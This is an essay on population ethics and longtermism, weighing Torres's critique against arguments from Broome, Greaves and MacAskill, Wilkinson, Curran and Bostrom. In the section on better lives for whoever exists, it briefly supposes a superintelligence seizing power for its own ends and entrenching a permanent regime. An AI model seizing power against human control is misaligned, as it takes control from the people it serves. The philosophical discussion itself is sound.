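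Frick replies by rejecting a version of the principle that the ranking of two outcomes cannot depend on what other options are available. Without that principle, we cannot simply combine comparisons made between different pairs of worlds. Broome himself suggests that neutrality may survive as a claim about what we ought to do. In *The Value of a Person*, he describes a couple who stay childless because they prefer it, and observes that we think they had no reason to have a happy child, rather than a reason that their preference outweighed. Torres could take up this suggestion and accept that a larger happy population would be better while denying that we have any responsibility to create one.

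Broome's argument also doesn't establish premise 3, because the single neutral level need not be the point at which life stops being worth living. If the neutral level were 20, saving people would still matter more than creating them, because giving an existing person another 50 units of wellbeing would improve the world by 50, while adding a person with a wellbeing of 50 would improve it by 30.

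### Universal sterility

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many people would suffer because they had wanted children. She thinks there would also be "some additional badness", because nobody would be around to listen to music, laugh at a joke or enjoy the beauty of nature. Torres disagrees, and says we obviously shouldn't cry for the billions who could have existed as we cry for the victims of wars and genocides. Narveson had reached much the same conclusion in 1967. He thought we may prefer a universe with people in it, but that this is a matter of taste, not morality.

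In Balwit's case, humanity also ends against its will and with much left undone, so the case doesn't test only whether the missing lives matter. Bramble describes an extinction without these features. In the distant future, people have achieved everything there is to achieve, live lives as good as possible, and unanimously decide not to have children. He sees nothing to regret in this, although it prevents trillions of happy lives. He thinks ordinary extinction would be deeply sad because it would cut the human story short, and that longtermists mistake this sadness for badness.

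Bramble also imagines a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can ever visit or contact. He thinks it would not be bad at all to put the wand down and get on with your life. Many people would agree that you had done nothing wrong, but they might still think the universe would have been better with those beings in it. Broome draws this distinction between goodness and responsibility.

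### Survey evidence

The few surveys on neutrality suggest that it isn't the common-sense view philosophers often take it to be. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy overall. Participants rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The two ratings were about equally far from the midpoint, although the researchers had expected unhappiness to weigh more heavily.

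They repeated the experiment with 369 people, some of whom imagined an empty world and others a world of 10 billion. The average ratings for adding a happy person were 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. For an unhappy person they were 2.38 and 3.14. Participants again rejected neutrality, but their ratings did not fit total utilitarianism either, since it holds that a new life adds the same amount however many people already exist. In a further study, the researchers told 789 people to assume that overpopulation would not be a problem. Those asked about happy civilisations preferred one of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one of a billion to one of ten billion.

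In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of participants thought that a child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to a couple's decision about whether to have the child. Only 15 percent thought that suffering was relevant and happiness was not. Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’* that confounding factors make the study invalid.

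David Reinstein summarises two evaluations of the work by Caviola and colleagues, commissioned by The Unjournal, an organisation that reviews published research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. The other, anonymous evaluator objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's actual view. Reinstein found no follow-up studies. More importantly for the dispute with Torres, neither experiment on adding people asked participants to compare creating someone with saving someone. The results are some evidence against strict neutrality, but participants could have given the same answers while thinking that saving a life is far more important than creating one.

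### Death and replacement

A utilitarian who sees people as containers of value can still think a death is worse than a non-birth, by counting thwarted plans among the bad things a container can hold. Chappell observes that most of us would not think it good for someone to be struck down in the prime of life and replaced by a slightly happier substitute. He suggests that utilitarians can agree if they count death as bad for thwarting a person's plans, projects and goals, as well as for preventing future happiness. Suppose your friend's death prevents 40 units of future happiness and is bad by a further 15 units because it ruins her plans. Creating someone who would have 40 units of happiness would make up for the lost happiness but not for the ruined plans.

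If thwarted plans make your friend's life go worse, they already count towards total wellbeing. Premise 3 would still be true of losses of equal value, but your friend's death and Jack's non-birth would no longer be an example of such losses. If thwarted plans are bad beyond their effect on wellbeing, Chappell's proposal departs from strict total utilitarianism. Either way, the proposal doesn't help much with newborn babies, who have no plans to thwart.

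Conversely, a token-pluralist, who values each person's welfare separately, rejects the container picture but can still think that creating a happy life adds as much value as saving one. Someone who is not a utilitarian might welcome a new person because people matter for their own sake. According to Bramble, MacAskill thinks it is good in itself for there to be one more sufficiently happy person, but believes in rights that limit what we may do for the greater good. He also gives extra weight to the interests of people alive now, so he wouldn't need to flip a coin between Torres's two buttons.

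Giving existing people extra weight is enough to reject premise 3, but it doesn't stop the longtermist's calculation. Frick describes a weak form of neutrality on which we have some reason to create happy people but a much stronger one to give existing people the same benefit. Suppose saving a life counts a thousand times as much as creating one. With 10^14 lives to come, the extinction button is worth only a thousand rescues, so we should save the million. With Bostrom's 10^23 lives, it is worth a trillion rescues, so we should press the extinction button instead. The rescue button wins however large the future population is only if creating a happy person counts for nothing, which is the strict neutrality Broome argues against.

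## Reasons to care about the far future without total utilitarianism

Most longtermists deny premise 4, that the case for longtermism rests on total utilitarianism. In his reply to Torres's mini-book, Belfield accepted that total utilitarianism strongly supports longtermism but thought that people with many other ethical views could endorse longtermism too. Balwit likewise denies, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, that total utilitarianism is an inherent part of longtermism.

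### The present, the past and civilisational virtue

Belfield relied on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives several reasons for preventing human extinction. One is that extinction would probably kill everyone alive at the time. Another draws on the idea of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. We can't repay earlier generations, but we can pass on the knowledge and institutions they left us. Ord also thinks of humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. On this view, a civilisation that gambles its whole future for short-term gain is imprudent and impatient, like a reckless teenager.

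Ord also defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential without saying what we should do with that potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to decide, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Belfield points out that people could decide never to leave Earth, and longtermists need not regard this as a catastrophe. This answers Torres's claim that "potential" has total utilitarianism built into it, at least as Ord uses the word.

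None of these reasons treats people as containers, but their strength is hard to judge. A debt to our ancestors doesn't grow with the number of our descendants, and a small population might meet it by looking after the libraries. The appeal to prudence presupposes that the future is worth protecting, since gambling with something worthless isn't imprudent. These reasons could make human survival one of our key priorities, which is all that Balwit's definition of longtermism requires, but they don't obviously make it more important than everything else, the way strong longtermism does.

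### Better lives for whoever exists

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill first assume total utilitarianism "for simplicity", then ask whether their case holds without it. They concede that if we could influence the far future only by preventing extinction, their case might depend on controversial views about the value of creating people. But we may also be able to cause a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how well the future goes rather than in whether there are people in it.

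Their example is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. If an authoritarian state built it first, its leader could use it to dominate the world and then hand power to an AI with the same goals. An AI doesn't age and can copy itself, so the regime could last as long as civilisation. Alternatively, a superintelligence could seize power for its own ends and settle the stars with a huge workforce of AIs, whose lives might matter morally too. In both scenarios a very large population exists whatever we do, and we affect only how good its members' lives are.

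Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 percent or more over the coming century. They assume that a billion dollars of well-directed spending would cut this risk by 1 percent, which is an absolute reduction of 10^-5, or 10^-12 for each $100. If 10^14 lives are to come, spending $100 this way does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives. This calculation treats a catastrophe as the loss of every future life. If a catastrophe would instead halve the wellbeing of 10^14 people who will exist anyway, spending $100 to reduce the risk still does as much good as saving 50 lives.

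These figures are much less secure than the ones for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their better-documented examples do worse than bednets if there are 10^14 lives to come. In that case, $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds 0.02 future lives, and $100 spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids adds 0.00003. Both do far better if the future is larger, but they work by preventing extinction, and a person-affecting view gives us little reason to do that for the sake of future people.

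### The non-identity problem

Even the AI example runs into the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Who exists depends on which sperm meets which egg, and small changes in people's lives alter when they conceive. So after a few centuries, any policy with large effects on society will have led to an almost entirely different set of people. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources, leaving people 300 years from now with poor lives that are still worth living. If we had conserved the resources, those people would never have been born, so our choice seems to have made none of them worse off.

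The argument for caring about the far future fails on narrow person-affecting views, because on those views we can't rank two outcomes that contain different people. Wide person-affecting views avoid this problem by matching people in one outcome with people in the other, regardless of who they are, and comparing their wellbeing. Greaves and MacAskill note that preventing an AI catastrophe is still an improvement on wide views. They dismiss narrow views as implausible because of what those views imply about different populations.

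A committed defender of a narrow view won't be persuaded by that, but Torres would find such a view hard to hold. Torres thinks we should not leave nuclear waste for people living 5,000 years from now, and our policy on nuclear waste will affect who those people are. Torres could say that poisoning someone wrongs them even if they would not otherwise have existed. That would explain a duty not to leave dangerous waste, but not why we should make good lives better. If Torres adopts a wide view instead, they have to accept that trajectory changes can matter a great deal.

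Showing that an outcome is better does not show that we must bring it about. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that the non-identity problem makes the second claim harder to establish. Greaves and MacAskill hold that when enough is at stake, we ought to do what is best, because our ordinary permission to favour our own projects becomes insignificant. Mogensen doubts this principle, and thinks our reasons to bring about a better future may be weaker when it would contain different people and so would not benefit anyone who would otherwise have been worse off.

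### Counting only people alive now

Neither the non-identity problem nor neutrality about creating people affects our reasons to protect people who already exist. The table compares the expected benefits to the 8 billion people alive today with those on the total view.

| Cut in extinction risk | Existing people saved | Lives saved on the total view, with 10^14 to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (10^-8) | 80 | 1 million |
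| 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) | 80,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 100 billion |

Torres's two-button case uses the cut in the first row. Someone who counts only existing people would compare 80 lives with a million and press the rescue button. If the other button cut the risk by one in a thousand, they would press that one instead, because it would save 8 million.

The second row shows the reduction in risk that Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars could buy. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that money would save 80,000 existing people, while bednets would save 250,000 for the same price. So AI safety does about a third as much good as bednets if we count only people alive now, and 4,000 times as much on the total view. Their pandemic figures are far less favourable. Spending $250 billion to cut a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by 1% would save about 3,600 existing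 people, at nearly $70 million each, although it would also prevent many smaller outbreaks.

Even $70 million a life is not wildly more than rich countries pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Suppose a government with 300 million citizens will pay up to $10 million to prevent one death. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by one in a thousand prevents 300,000 expected deaths, so it is worth up to $3 trillion. A cut of one in 100 million is worth only $30 million. Shulman and Thornley see this limit on spending as an advantage. Under the longtermist argument, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for small reductions in risk, and they think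 democratic governments cannot base policy on that. So they defend many of the policies longtermists want, but not longtermism itself.

Counting only existing people also changes which catastrophes matter most. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* contrasts a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everybody. Survivors of the first might eventually rebuild a world full of people, whereas the second leaves a barren Earth. For people alive now, the second war adds 80 million deaths to 7.92 billion, which makes it about 1 percent worse. The rest of the difference Balwit has in mind consists almost entirely of the lives of people who would be born later.

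Bostrom recognised this limit in "Astronomical Waste". In a section on person-affecting utilitarianism, he estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He thought this loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not dominate everything else. He added that some people then alive might survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of a settled universe, so a person-affecting utilitarian should care about settling it quickly as well as safely.

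He develops this thought in a recent working paper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

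This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If safety research reduces the risk over time, Bostrom finds that waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years, because people keep dying in the meantime.

A total utilitarian would reach a very different conclusion. Suppose 10^14 people would live for 70 years each if humanity survives, with or without superintelligence. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then reduce the expected total by 7 × 10^13 years of life. That is more than six times the years all 8 billion existing people could gain by living to 1,400. So concern for existing people cannot replace concern for future lives, and can even justify gambling with them. Bostrom does not endorse the gamble. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*,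 he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

### What a critic has to deny

Torres and other critics often treat longtermism as something we can reject on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts about the future. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that this is much harder than it looks. He compares two kinds of outcome. In the first, people alive now have great lives and later people have merely okay ones. In the second, people alive now have merely okay lives and later people have great ones. The later people are different individuals in each outcome, which raises the non-identity problem. Critics of longtermism will want to say that the second kind of outcome is never better, however many future people there are.

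In a small example, Nora is alive now and everyone else might live later. A great life scores 1, an okay life scores 0, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Nora | Fay | Gus | Hal | Ivy | Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: great present, okay future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B: okay present, great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| D | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

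A and C contain the same people, and C is better for Gus and worse for nobody, so C is better than A. B and C each contain two great lives and one okay life. If the value of an outcome doesn't depend on who has which life, B and C are equally good, so B is also better than A.

Torres's obvious reply is that people are not interchangeable, so it matters who has which life. Wilkinson expects a reply like this and offers a second argument that doesn't assume people are interchangeable. It assumes only that we can rank any two outcomes with the same number of people, and that when people live makes no difference in itself. The critic denies that B is better than A because Nora, the only person in both, is better off in A. By the same reasoning, D is not better than B, because only Hal is in both and he is better off in B. Nor is A better than D, because only Fay is in both and she is better off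 in D. So A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as D, and D is at least as good as A, which is possible only if all three are equally good. But C is better than A, so it must also be better than D. The critic has to deny this too, because only Fay is in both C and D and she is better off in D.

The critic's best reply is that some of these outcomes can't be ranked. Narrow person-affecting views imply this, but Broome's argument about greedy neutrality shows that denying a ranking creates another problem.

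Wilkinson then adds risk, assuming that we have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving the far future. The argument starts with a great future that is certain, then repeatedly lowers its probability very slightly while making future people's lives vastly better if it comes about. If each exchange is an improvement, a long enough series of them ends in a 1 in 1,000 chance that is still better than benefiting everyone alive now. To stop the sequence, we must at some point refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Wilkinson finds this absurd. Others may think it no stranger than letting a tiny chance of a fantastic future outweigh a certain benefit to everyone alive.

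Wilkinson extends the results to extinction by assuming that adding someone with an excellent life never makes an otherwise better outcome worse. But even the worse outcomes in his examples have future people in them, and the better ones have better future lives as well as more of them. Someone who is strictly neutral about creating people could accept that assumption and still see nothing bad about future people never existing. His arguments therefore support trajectory changes more strongly than they support preventing extinction.

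### Limits on adding up claims

Wilkinson's longtermism is a claim about which outcomes are better. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, grants that work on the far future may do the most good but denies that we ought to do it. She imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make the passengers late. She argues that the bystander must save the man however many passengers there are, because their small complaints can't add up to outweigh his claim not to be killed.

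Curran thinks the same reasoning counts against most work on the far future. In her main case, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, halving each citizen's risk of dying in a single catastrophe from one in a million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but each citizen's chance of survival improves by only 1 in 2 million. Curran argues that such a small claim to help isn't relevant when someone else faces near-certain death. We would think it wrong to refuse to cross a road to save a choking child because of a minute chance of being run over.

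Arthur might answer that we should look at outcomes instead of individual chances, since people will die if the catastrophe happens. But the 50 lives are only an average. Either all 100 million people die or nobody does, and Arthur is almost certain that the research won't change which happens. So he can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die because he expects to save 50 others. If each citizen instead faced a separate risk, he could expect to save about 50, and Curran accepts that this might justify funding the research.

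Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same kind of claims on us as anyone else. This makes her argument stronger than Torres's remark about Scanlon's contractualism, which left open what we owe to people who will exist. She argues that what we can do for future people is usually too uncertain to outweigh the needs of someone dying now.

However, Curran's argument does not support an objection specific to possible people, because the 100 million citizens in her example could all be alive today. If the argument works, it also counts against spending to protect the present population from rare disasters whenever the money could save identifiable patients instead. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) held that a plausible theory should let us attend to catastrophic risks and should also forbid us to let the man on the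 track die, but she suggested that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

### What longtermists appeal to in practice

A critic can accept that other arguments for longtermism exist and reply that longtermists mostly rely on the future lives that extinction would prevent. Longtermists' own replies to Torres provide a good deal of evidence for this. Balwit explains that humanity's "potential" refers concretely to "the billions of people who now do not get to exist". Belfield points out that we need not count simulated minds or space colonies, because trillions of people could still live on Earth. Leaving these out makes the numbers more believable, but the argument still depends on how many people could exist.

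Balwit also mentions a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, which would be terrible for the people living under it even if creating people has no value. So longtermists have a case that avoids Torres's objection, but it doesn't support everything they recommend. Someone who stopped counting merely possible people would still have strong reasons to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but much less reason to spend money on preventing asteroid impacts.

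### Read and Torres's two worlds

Torres and the philosopher Rupert Read also prefer a small population that lasts for 300,000 years to one twice as large that ends within a lifetime. If everyone is equally well off and the larger population has twice as many people in all, a total utilitarian must prefer the larger one. Many people will agree with Read and Torres.

But Torres has also dismissed possible people as figments of the imagination, and it is hard to see whom the longer history would be better for. Nearly everyone in it belongs to later generations, who would have lost nothing if history had been short, because they would never have existed. Torres could say that a short history is worse for the people who live in it, since they may die early or live knowing that nobody will come after them. That is consistent with the dismissal, but it doesn't explain why Torres prefers 300,000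 years to, say, 300, since someone has to be last in either case.

A more promising answer is that a long human history is valuable in itself, perhaps because each generation can add to what earlier ones began. Torres can accept this without thinking that we owe possible people anything. But this answer is close to Ord's appeal to the past, and it gives Torres a reason to prevent extinction. It also fits badly with their claim that value exists for the sake of benefiting people, because a long history would need to have value beyond its benefits to the people who live through it.
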